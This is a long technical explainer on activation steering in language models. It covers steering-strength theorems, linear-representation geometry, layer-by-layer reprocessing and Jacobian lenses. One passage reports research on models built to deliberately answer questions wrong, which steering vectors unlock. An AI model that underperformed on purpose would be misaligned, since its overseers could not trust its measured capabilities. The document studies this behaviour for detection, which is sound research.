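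Because the logits are linear in $h_j$, adding $\alpha v$ adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two groups' average logits. After perfect training, the logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax ignores. Steering therefore adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of token $z$, with

$$M(z)=\frac1q\log\frac{\prod_{i\in P}p(z\mid c_i)}{\prod_{i\in N}p(z\mid c_i)}$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M(z)$ the token's log-odds. It is the average log-probability of $z$ after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Steering multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

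$$p_\alpha(z\mid c_j)=\frac{p(z\mid c_j)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c_j)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

The formula no longer contains the vectors $h_j$, so the effect of steering in this model depends only on the statistics of the training data. For target tokens, $M(z)=\log(a_z/b_z)$, which is positive, and for all other tokens $M(z)$ is zero or negative.

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens: "ecstatic" and "happy" for joy, "gloomy" for sadness, and "Tuesday" for an unrelated concept. The steering vector is the mean activation for joyful contexts minus the mean activation for gloomy ones, and we add it to the activation for a gloomy context.

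| Token | $M(z)$ | $\alpha=0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| happy | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| gloomy | −1.45 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At $\alpha=1$, the gloomy context has exactly the same probabilities as a joyful one. At larger $\alpha$, the model produces distributions that no context in its training data had.

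### Three theorems about steering strength

Theorem 3.3 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describes the paths of single tokens. It follows from the rate at which a token's probability changes,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z)=p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z)-\bar M(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, so the average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of $M$. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$.

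The probabilities of most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall. In the example, "Tuesday" peaks at about $\alpha=0.5$ and "happy" at about 1.5. Off-target tokens always peak before target tokens, because their $M$ is lower. The tokens with the highest $M$ rise throughout, and those with the lowest fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful range of strengths, in which the target tokens are already the most likely but the probability hasn't yet concentrated on one or two of them. The peaks depend on the context, so the best $\alpha$ differs between prompts.

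Theorem 3.6 concerns a whole concept $\mathcal C$. The total probability of its tokens is

$$p_\alpha(\mathcal C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r+\nu(\alpha))}}$$

where $r$ is the log-odds of the concept before steering and $\nu(\alpha)$ is the amount by which steering has changed them. This is the S-curve from the two-answer case. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it with the tanh function, which is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. By itself the formula predicts little, because a suitable $\nu$ can put any curve between 0 and 1 into this form. The real prediction concerns $\nu$. Its slope is the average $M$ inside the concept minus the average $M$ outside it. For the target concept this slope is always positive, and it can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest $M$ in the vocabulary.

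In the example, the log-odds of a joyful token are −2.75, 0.20, 2.96 and 5.75 at $\alpha$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. They increase almost linearly, even though the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. The two-answer account can therefore be a good approximation for a concept even when it fails for individual words. A non-target concept loses probability steadily as $\alpha$ increases if all its tokens have a lower $M$ than the rest of the vocabulary. If it contains neither the token with the highest $M$ nor the one with the lowest, its probability falls to zero at both extremes of $\alpha$.

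Theorem 3.8 gives the cost of weak steering, measured by the increase in cross-entropy on the training data:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big)+o(\alpha^2)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $c_j$, the variance is over next tokens $Z$ drawn from the unsteered probabilities for that context, and $o(\alpha^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible relative to $\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. If a vector raised every logit equally, the variance would be zero and the cross-entropy would not change. The more unevenly a vector changes the logits of likely tokens, the more it raises the cross-entropy. In the gloomy context above, the cross-entropy rises by about 0.005 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.022 at $\alpha=0.2$, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase.

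The cross-entropy has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already minimises it, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The same reasoning applies to some real networks, because adding one vector at every position amounts to changing a bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. If training has found the best value for that bias, a small change to it has no first-order effect on the training loss. On other kinds of text, a linear term can remain, and weak steering in the right direction could reduce the loss.

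### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. For each vector they averaged activations over 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't.

The next-token plots show the eight tokens that were most likely at $\alpha=200$. Most of their probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. But a token whose probability peaks early and fades is unlikely to be among the top eight at $\alpha=200$, so the plots are better evidence that probabilities rise and fall than that off-target tokens peak first.

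$M$ was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at high steering strength. The dominant tokens generally didn't have the most extreme $M$ when the researchers steered an intermediate layer, but they did when the researchers steered the final layer. No attention or MLP layers remain after that point, so the real network most closely resembles the simplified model there.

The estimates of concept probability came from another language model, Gemma 3 12B, which judged whether the concept was present in each of 32 completions per prompt, for 12 prompts at every strength. The curves were mostly S-shaped. They were cleaner for joy than for lying, less consistent in Llama 2 7B than in other models, and erratic when the vector was added to an early layer. In some cases, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the model wrote degenerate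 text instead of text about the concept.

The judging method also affected the curves. The judge accepted any word related to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a high score doesn't mean the steered model wrote well. With the evil vector in Gemma 3 1B, the measured concept probability rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early rise came from completions with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that early rise.

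In every model, the cross-entropy curve was U-shaped around $\alpha=0$ and flattened at extreme strengths. The U-shape supports the theorem only weakly, since any smooth loss with its minimum near zero would look similar. A stricter test would compare the measured curvature with the predicted variance of $M$.

### Changing one concept while others stay constant

An earlier theory makes a stronger claim about side effects. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked when adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. They work with $\lambda$, the vector that the unembedding multiplies after all layers and the final normalization. The probability of word $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda^{\top}\gamma_y}$, where $\gamma_y$ is the row of the unembedding for $y$.

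In this theory, a concept is the single respect in which the words in a pair differ, such as gender for "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and capitalization do in "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". The theory assumes that every pair for a concept $W$ differs in the same direction, so that $\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{woman}}-\gamma_{\text{man}}$ are positive multiples of a single vector $\bar\gamma_W$.

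The right steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a dot product of zero with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every separable concept $Z$. Adding $c\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda$ changes the log-odds within a pair of words by

$$c\,\bar\lambda_W^{\top}(\gamma_{y_1}-\gamma_{y_0})$$

This grows steadily with $c$ for "queen" against "king" and is always zero for "King" against "king". This result is Theorem 2.5. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the case the theorem covers as an ideal one in which steering does no unintended harm.

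To find $\bar\lambda_W$ in practice, Park and colleagues assume that the gender of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is statistically independent of its capitalization, and likewise for other separable concepts. It follows that $\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The best steering vector therefore generally points in a different direction from the difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king".

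Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 26 of which had a consistent direction. After the prompt "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "queen" as the steering strength $\lambda$ grew. The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. Since the logits are exactly linear in $\lambda$, these shifts in log-odds follow from the unembedding matrix alone and are the same for every prompt. The experiment shows that the matrix has the required geometry, but it doesn't test whether the model's layers preserve that geometry. Park and colleagues explicitly leave intermediate layers aside.

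The geometric evidence is also disputed. Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the theory's inner product. A LessWrong forum post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that this orthogonality also appears where it shouldn't. If so, near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem allows the probability of off-target concepts to change, which they note disagrees slightly with Park and colleagues' Theorem 2.5. They attribute the disagreement partly to different definitions. Both results can hold in the four-token example because Theorem 2.5 is about the ratio between off-target tokens' probabilities, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the probability itself. If "Tuesday" and "TUESDAY" both have $M=0$ and share that row of the table, their combined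 probability falls from 0.30 to 0.04 at $\alpha=2$, but the ratio between them stays the same at every $\alpha$. Real models can also violate Theorem 2.5 if the vector has a nonzero dot product with other concepts' directions.

Steering can have side effects even when no later layers process the changed vector. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) added the weights of a linear probe for third-person verbs to Gemma 3 4B's final vector for a sentence that ended "to build and". This should have moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", but at intermediate strengths much of it went to the unrelated token "to".

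Their alternative, dual steering, takes the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's probability, and moves it by $t\beta$, where $\beta$ is the probe's weight vector and $t$ the strength. It then finds the vector $\lambda$ that produces the new average. They prove that, among all vectors with the same probe score, the one whose output distribution is closest to the original lies on the path $\lambda$ follows as $t$ varies. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Plain addition finds the vector nearest in Euclidean distance, which need not have the closest output distribution.

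### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the straight-line account to vectors added inside the network. They treat the language model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of that belief are the sum of the prior log-odds and the evidence in the prompt. Worked examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log-odds are

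$$\log o = a\,m+b+g\,N^{1-\kappa}$$

The slope $a$ gives the effect of one unit of steering, $b$ is the starting log-odds, and $g$ and $\kappa$ describe how quickly evidence accumulates as examples are added. The steering term depends on the assumptions that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and that a logistic classifier could recover the belief from it. Adding $m$ times the concept's direction then shifts the classifier's input by the same amount for every prompt.

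The formula predicts how steering changes the number of examples the model needs before the persona becomes more likely than not. With the invented values $a=2$, $b=-4$, $g=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.5$, that number is 64 without steering, 16 at $m=1$ and 144 at $m=-1$.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about a persona such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. For steering strengths they left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not.

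The strongest part of this evidence is that a unit of steering shifts the log-odds by about the same amount after many examples as after few. A network's smoothness alone wouldn't guarantee that the two effects add in this way. The Bayesian interpretation is harder to test, because any mechanism that added a constant to the log-odds would fit the same equation.

The fits also use averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Averaging the two prompts in the first table gives probabilities of 0.06, 0.26, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94. These form a smooth S-curve, but their log-odds rise by only 0.5 to 0.8 per unit of $\alpha$, compared with 1 for each prompt. A good fit to the average therefore doesn't show that every prompt shifts by the same amount. Braun found that steering effects in Llama 2 7B vary from sample to sample, which is a reason to check each prompt separately.

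The straight line also has a limited range. The S-curve held for $m$ between −3 and 3 on three of the datasets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. The pattern broke down at larger strengths, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the belief linearly only within part of its activation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) accepts the account when a concept's geometry is linear, but says the effects of adding a vector are less clear when it isn't.

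### How normalization and later layers bend the line

Normalization alone is enough to end the straight line. Suppose no later layer responds, $v$ is perpendicular to the stream, and its relative strength at the final normalization is $\rho$. Let $x_0$ be the unsteered log-odds between two answers and $k$ the log-odds that a stream pointing entirely along $v$ would give. From the shares derived for a perpendicular addition,

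$$x(\rho)=\frac{x_0+\rho\,k}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

A model without normalization would give only the numerator. The table compares the two for $k=6$.

| Relative strength $\rho$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from $x_0=-2$ | −2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| With normalization, from $x_0=-2$ | −2 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| With normalization, from $x_0=2$ | 2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |

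The straight line is a good approximation for the first prompt up to a relative strength of about 0.5, but at a strength of 1 it is too high by more than one unit. At that strength, the same vector also shifts the two prompts by different amounts, adding 4.8 to the log-odds of the first and 3.7 to those of the second. Normalization therefore makes the linear account inaccurate at high strengths, both in its constant slope and in its equal shift for all prompts.

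A more serious problem is that none of these accounts models the later layers separately. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no later layers, and the analysis by Park and colleagues starts after the last layer. Bigelow and colleagues steer inside a real network, but their single fitted slope $a$ combines the vector's direct effect with everything the later layers add or cancel. They found that steering usually had a clear effect at only one or a few layers, and in one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect on behavior at all. The formula can describe such a failure with a slope near zero, but the slope doesn't show whether the later layers erased the vector or never used it.

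## Tracking the vector layer by layer: direct effects on the output and reprocessing

Researchers can separate a steering vector's direct effect on the output from the effect of later layers reprocessing it. They can either measure how the residual stream changes at each later layer or let the vector reach only some of the layers.

### Splitting the change in the logits

At a position that receives the vector, the final stream is $h^L+\alpha v+R(\alpha)$, where $R(\alpha)$ is the total change in the outputs of the later layers. To find the direct effect, a researcher runs the unsteered model to the end, adds $\alpha v$ to its final stream, and applies the final normalization and the unembedding:

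$$D(\alpha)=W_U\big[N(h^L+\alpha v)-N(h^L)\big]$$

The reprocessed effect is the rest of the change in the logits:

$$P(\alpha)=W_U\big[N(h^L+\alpha v+R(\alpha))-N(h^L+\alpha v)\big]$$

$D$ and $P$ add up exactly to the total change, but the split between them depends on a convention, because normalization divides by the length of the whole stream. Suppose $\alpha v$ alone raises the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 1. If the later layers' responses make the final stream 25% longer, the same $\alpha v$ adds only 0.8 in the steered run. The definition above counts this reduction of 0.2 as part of the reprocessed effect, so the direct effect is still 1. Measuring the contribution of $\alpha v$ inside the steered run would instead give a direct effect of 0.8.

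If the researcher adds the vector after the last block, no attention or MLP layer follows, so $R(\alpha)$ is zero and the direct effect is the whole effect. The vector also can't change the activations at other positions, since no attention layer is left to carry it there. It can still influence later text. If it changes the first word of an answer, every layer processes the new word as input when the model generates the rest.

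### A last-layer vector that mostly changes the first word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used this special case in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on math problems, with one vector at the output of one layer in each run. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training adjusted the vector to make correct solutions more likely. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on six math benchmarks, with tokens sampled from the model's probabilities.

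| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector achieved half the gain of full fine-tuning, even though no later layer processed it. To see which tokens the vector promotes, Sinii and colleagues compared it with each token's row of the unembedding matrix. The closest match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Across 1,000 problems, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token. Almost all of this increase came at the first generated token, although the vector was present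 at every position.

The S-shaped relation between log-odds and probability can explain this concentration. Raising a token's log-odds by 3 raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.69, but from 0.0001 to only 0.002. "To" is a plausible first word of a solution but rarely a plausible later one, so the same increase in log-odds can raise its probability much more at the start.

In a causal test, the unsteered model continued from an answer that began with "To". Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. Most of the vector's benefit therefore came from the model's ordinary processing of text that begins with "To". The other quarter presumably comes from smaller changes to other tokens.

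The pattern was weaker in Llama. The closest tokens were "final" and "Step", with cosines of only 0.12 and 0.11, and the largest increase in probability was for "Step" at the first position. Starting the answer with "Step" also helped the unsteered model, and this prefix worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector is still added after the first token and disturbs later steps. With greedy decoding, Llama scored 21.6 with the last-layer vector and 21.5 without it, so the gain in the table may come from making the model's choices less random. In Qwen, the vector still raised accuracy from 24.8 to 38.7. In both models, training on a second dataset produced the same favored tokens as the first.

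### What a single remaining block adds

A vector added at the output of the second-to-last layer passes through only one attention layer and one MLP before the unembedding, so each can be tested in turn. Sinii and colleagues did this by adding the trained vector at different points in the last block and measuring accuracy each time.

| Test | Parts that receive the vector |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | Attention, MLP and unembedding |
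| Skip-Attn | MLP and unembedding |
| Skip-Layer | Unembedding only |
| Single projection | The queries, keys or values of one attention head |

Skip-Layer measures the direct effect alone. In both models, its accuracy was close to that of the last-layer vector and well below that of the unmodified setting. Skip-Attn kept over half of the vector's gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so much of the benefit didn't require attention.

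The models differed in how attention supplied the rest. In Qwen, adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head had little effect, but adding it to the values of one particular head closed the gap to the full result. The vector therefore didn't need to change which positions that head read from. In Llama, no single projection closed the gap. The researchers also steered whole heads, either one at a time or all but one, and found no single head responsible, so they infer that several heads act together.

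New vectors trained at the point just after attention reached accuracies of 38.8 in Qwen and 19.9 in Llama, at least about as high as those of the vectors that pass through attention. A vector can therefore do equally well without passing through the last attention layer. The original Llama vector may still have worked through attention, though, since the new one may produce the same accuracy in a different way.

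Sinii and colleagues' Skip-Layer results fit better with their description of the vector as acting both directly on the unembedding and through the MLP than with their statement attributing the effect "almost entirely" to the MLP. The accuracy gains from the last-layer vectors give a rough estimate of the direct effect. These gains were 15.1 points in Qwen and 3.0 in Llama, compared with 22.6 and 8.4 for the second-to-last layer. That would put the direct effect at about two thirds of the total in Qwen and one third in Llama. These shares are approximate because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the logits.

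The MLP also changed which tokens the vector favored. When the vector was added after attention in Qwen, it still favored "To" at the start. Later in the text, it favored words for continuing the work, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", as well as newlines and Python comment markers. The researchers suggest that these words discourage the model from ending its solution too early.

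### How the shift changes on its way up

For vectors in lower layers, there are too many components to test one by one. Sinii and colleagues instead ran the model on the same tokens with and without the vector, and at each later layer subtracted the stream without the vector from the stream with it. At the layer where they added the vector, this difference is the vector itself at every token. Above that layer, it also includes the changes the vector causes in later layers' outputs, which can differ from token to token.

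They summarized the shifts with two average cosines. The first is between each token's shift and the mean shift, which measures how consistent the effect is. The second is between each token's shift and the vector they had trained separately at that later layer. The table shows both averages by layer for the vector from layer 14 in Qwen.

| Layer of measurement | 17 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
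| Cosine with the mean shift | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with the vector trained at that layer | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Across all starting layers in Qwen, the cosine between the tokens' shifts and their mean was at least 0.8 one layer later and never fell below about 0.3. In Llama it fell as low as 0.24 in the middle layers before recovering. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the shifts drift but stay clustered around a common direction, though the clustering is loose. If all the shifts have the same length, an average cosine of 0.3 with the mean corresponds to an average cosine of 0.09 between two tokens' shifts. Much of the effect of a vector added at an early layer therefore depends on the token once it has passed through most of the network.

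The cosines in the second row fall close to zero. They would stay near 1 if an early vector turned into the same vector that training would find at a later layer, so the low values are evidence against this simple explanation for why many layers work about equally well. Still, 0.15 is well above chance, since two random directions in a stream of 3,584 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

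An earlier experiment with vectors for writing code found that perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behavior. To check whether this was true here, Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15, constraining them to be perpendicular to the original. Accuracy dropped with each one, and they infer from this that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms.

The final layer complicates that inference. In Qwen, vectors added at any layer from 0 to 26 caused similar average shifts in the stream just before the unembedding. The lowest cosine between these averages was 0.75, and they formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and another for layers 18 to 26. Their cosine with the last-layer vector, which was trained with no later layers left to respond, was only about 0.21. The later layers probably wrote much of the common shift, because different starting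 vectors led to similar results after passing through them.

In Qwen, vectors performed unusually poorly at layers 23 and 24, scoring 20.9 and 21.1, compared with 35.5 and 38.2 at layers 22 and 25. In an appendix, the researchers trained vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance recovered once they placed the vector after layer 25's input normalization, so they identify this normalization as the cause. They don't explain how it weakens the vector. The residual stream also carries an unnormalized copy of the layer-24 vector past layer 25, and it is unclear why that copy wasn't enough to maintain performance.

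Because reprocessing depends on the weights of later layers, changing those weights should change what a vector does. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of vectors, one per layer, between related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the general Qwen2.5 7B model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the mathematics model only 5%. Further training therefore preserves some of a model's responses to a vector and alters others.

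### Later layers as a linear map

For a small enough addition, calculus gives the whole effect of the later layers without testing each component. Treat the final stream as a function of the stream at block $\ell$. Its Jacobian $K$ is the matrix of derivatives of every coordinate of the output with respect to every coordinate of the input. To first order,

$$h^L(\alpha)\approx h^L+\alpha Kv=h^L+\alpha v+\alpha\,(K-I)\,v$$

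The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct route. The other term, $\alpha(K-I)v$, is the first-order version of $R(\alpha)$. Writing $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the derivatives of what two remaining blocks add to the stream, the Jacobian is

$$K=(I+M_2)(I+M_1)=I+M_1+M_2+M_2M_1$$

The change after two blocks includes the added vector itself, each block's own response to it, and the second block's response to the change in the first block's output. Small responses can build up over many blocks. If each of 20 blocks adds back 5% of the vector it receives, the vector ends up about 2.7 times as long, while if each removes 5%, about 36% of its length remains.

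The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, tested how much carries over between prompts. They used three chat models, each in two versions that deliberately answered multiple-choice questions wrong. For a set of questions with known answers, they used the Jacobians to find one vector $x$ that would make the right answer's logit the highest for every question. They recomputed the Jacobians as $x$ grew, since the original ones are accurate only near the starting point.

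A vector fitted to a single question generally failed on new questions. Tan and colleagues then fitted a vector to 40 questions, using only the five input directions that most strongly affected those questions' logits. Average accuracy on new questions across the six models rose from 0.05 to 0.85. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the five directions did better than a solution that hit every target logit exactly. The researchers hypothesize that the weaker directions are specific to the fitted questions. The strongest responses seem to be shared across questions of the same kind.

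For the same mathematical reason, it is risky to infer that two vectors work through different mechanisms because they are perpendicular. Forty questions with four answers each give 160 logits, while the residual stream in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 dimensions. To first order, the vector can therefore change along at least 3,424 independent directions without changing any of the 160 logits. Tan and colleagues' vectors were nearly perpendicular to the usual mean-difference direction, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05, yet both kinds of vector unlocked some of the same models.

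Sinii and colleagues' propagated shifts may likewise differ from the vectors trained at later layers mainly in directions that the remaining layers ignore. The similar shifts they found at the final layer are consistent with this explanation, but their test with perpendicular vectors is evidence against it. Multiplying both the propagated shift and the trained vector by the Jacobian and comparing the results would help test it.

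### The Jacobian lens

To find what a direction does in general, Anthropic researchers average the Jacobian over many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define one matrix per layer,

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or a later one in the text, and the prompts are 1,000 texts that resemble training data. The Jacobian lens then replaces all the later layers with this matrix:

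$$\mathrm{lens}(h^\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell\,h^\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell=I$ gives the ordinary logit lens. For a steering vector, the logit lens therefore shows only the direct effect, while the Jacobian lens also includes the average first-order response of the later layers. The Jacobian lens covers both the next token and tokens the model may write later. The residual stream contributes its identity term only where $t'=t$.

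Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where little processing remains, and differ in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. On problems with unspoken intermediate steps, it tended to skip those steps and show the final output.

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a vector $v_t$ for one token. The dot product $v_t^{\top}v$ gives the average first-order change in that token's logit from adding $v$, apart from rescaling by the final normalization. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by this product to describe what a direction disposes a model to say. The product is largest when $v$ points along $v_t$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that $v_t$ is therefore, on average, the steepest first-order steering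 direction for the token, since the average of the prompts' gradients is the gradient of the average logit.

Steering along these vectors shows how much later processing can matter. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added one token's vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every position of the user's message. In most trials the model named the injected concept only when it reached the relevant point in its answer. They didn't add the vector at the positions of the answer, so it had no direct effect there, and attention must have carried the information forward. Switching off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, chosen because they pass on such vectors most faithfully, cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had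 no such effect.

A related experiment suggests that only a small part of a typical mean-difference vector is responsible for its effect on what the model reports. The researchers built each concept vector by taking the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated each vector as a sum of 16 token vectors with non-negative weights, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and swapped in either the approximation or the remainder of another item's vector, scaled to the same size. The approximation brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%.

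Even the remainder's small effect depended on reprocessing. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the relevant token vectors' contributions to the residual stream at their unsteered values in all layers, that effect fell to zero. Later layers had apparently converted part of the remainder into the form that controls verbal reports. The test is somewhat biased toward token vectors because their definition already depends on what the model says. The remainder could still influence style or other behavior that the model doesn't put into words.

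MLP layers also respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next MLP and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, the outputs for token vectors were about ten times as long as those for random directions. The ratio stayed near 1 for the output directions of single neurons. The researchers caution that the response could differ in a real text, where the direction is added to everything else in the stream.

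### When an averaged Jacobian misleads

An average can hide strong effects that differ between prompts. Suppose a vector shifts the final stream by a length of 10 on every prompt, in one direction on 75% of prompts and in the opposite direction on the rest. The average shift has a length of 5. If the prompts split evenly, the average is zero, even though the vector still shifts the stream by 10 on each prompt.

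Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. They average only over later positions, and for a direction $v$ of length one they write

$$\lVert Jv\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the response. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau(v)$, measures how well the responses at different later positions agree in direction, and context coherence, $\rho_c(v)$, measures how well they agree across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. A vector that changes a text's topic can have high lag coherence because it can affect many positions in the same way, while one whose effect alternates from word to word, as with parts of speech, has low lag coherence. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" lowers context coherence because it reverses the effect of other information.

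The lens might miss the antonym vector of Todd and colleagues, even though that vector works reliably. The vector promotes a different word for every prompt, so an average over prompts would spread its effect thinly over many words.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula on two-layer transformers trained to predict tokens from a few hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how it changed from position to position, and how often another token reversed its meaning. The lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order. They studied only these small models in detail, but they also compared single-prompt and averaged Jacobians in four open language models and found that the two had different patterns of response strengths.

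*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) avoids the averaging by computing a separate linear map, called a detached Jacobian, for each input. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a map can reproduce the model's output for that input exactly. But computing the map requires holding the input-dependent parts of the network fixed, and an added vector changes some of those parts.

Every Jacobian, averaged or not, is also a first-order approximation, and normalization alone makes it inaccurate at a relative strength of 1 or more. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly uninterpretable tokens. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails over so many remaining layers. Running the steered model is a more reliable way to find out what a steering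 vector does when added in those layers.

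## Freezing and patching components: attention against MLPs

To find out whether attention heads or MLPs matter more for the reprocessed effect, researchers block the response of one or the other while the rest of the steered model runs as usual. For attention heads, they can work out part of the answer with algebra before running any experiment.

### What an added vector does inside an attention head

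Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at every position, and ignore normalization for now. The head then computes its queries, keys and values from $x_j+\alpha v$ instead of $x_j$. Its output is a weighted average of values, and its new weights $a'_{ij}$ still sum to one, so

$$\mathrm{head}'_i=\sum_{j\le i}a'_{ij}\,W_OW_Vx_j+\alpha\,W_OW_Vv$$

The last term is the same for every prompt and position, whether the head attends to the previous word or the start of the text, because the same $\alpha v$ is present everywhere.

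The attention weights depend on the scores. With $q_i=W_Qx_i$ and $k_j=W_Kx_j$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$, before division by $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$, becomes

$$q_i^{\top}k_j+\alpha\,(W_Qv)^{\top}k_j+\alpha\,q_i^{\top}W_Kv+\alpha^2(W_Qv)^{\top}W_Kv$$

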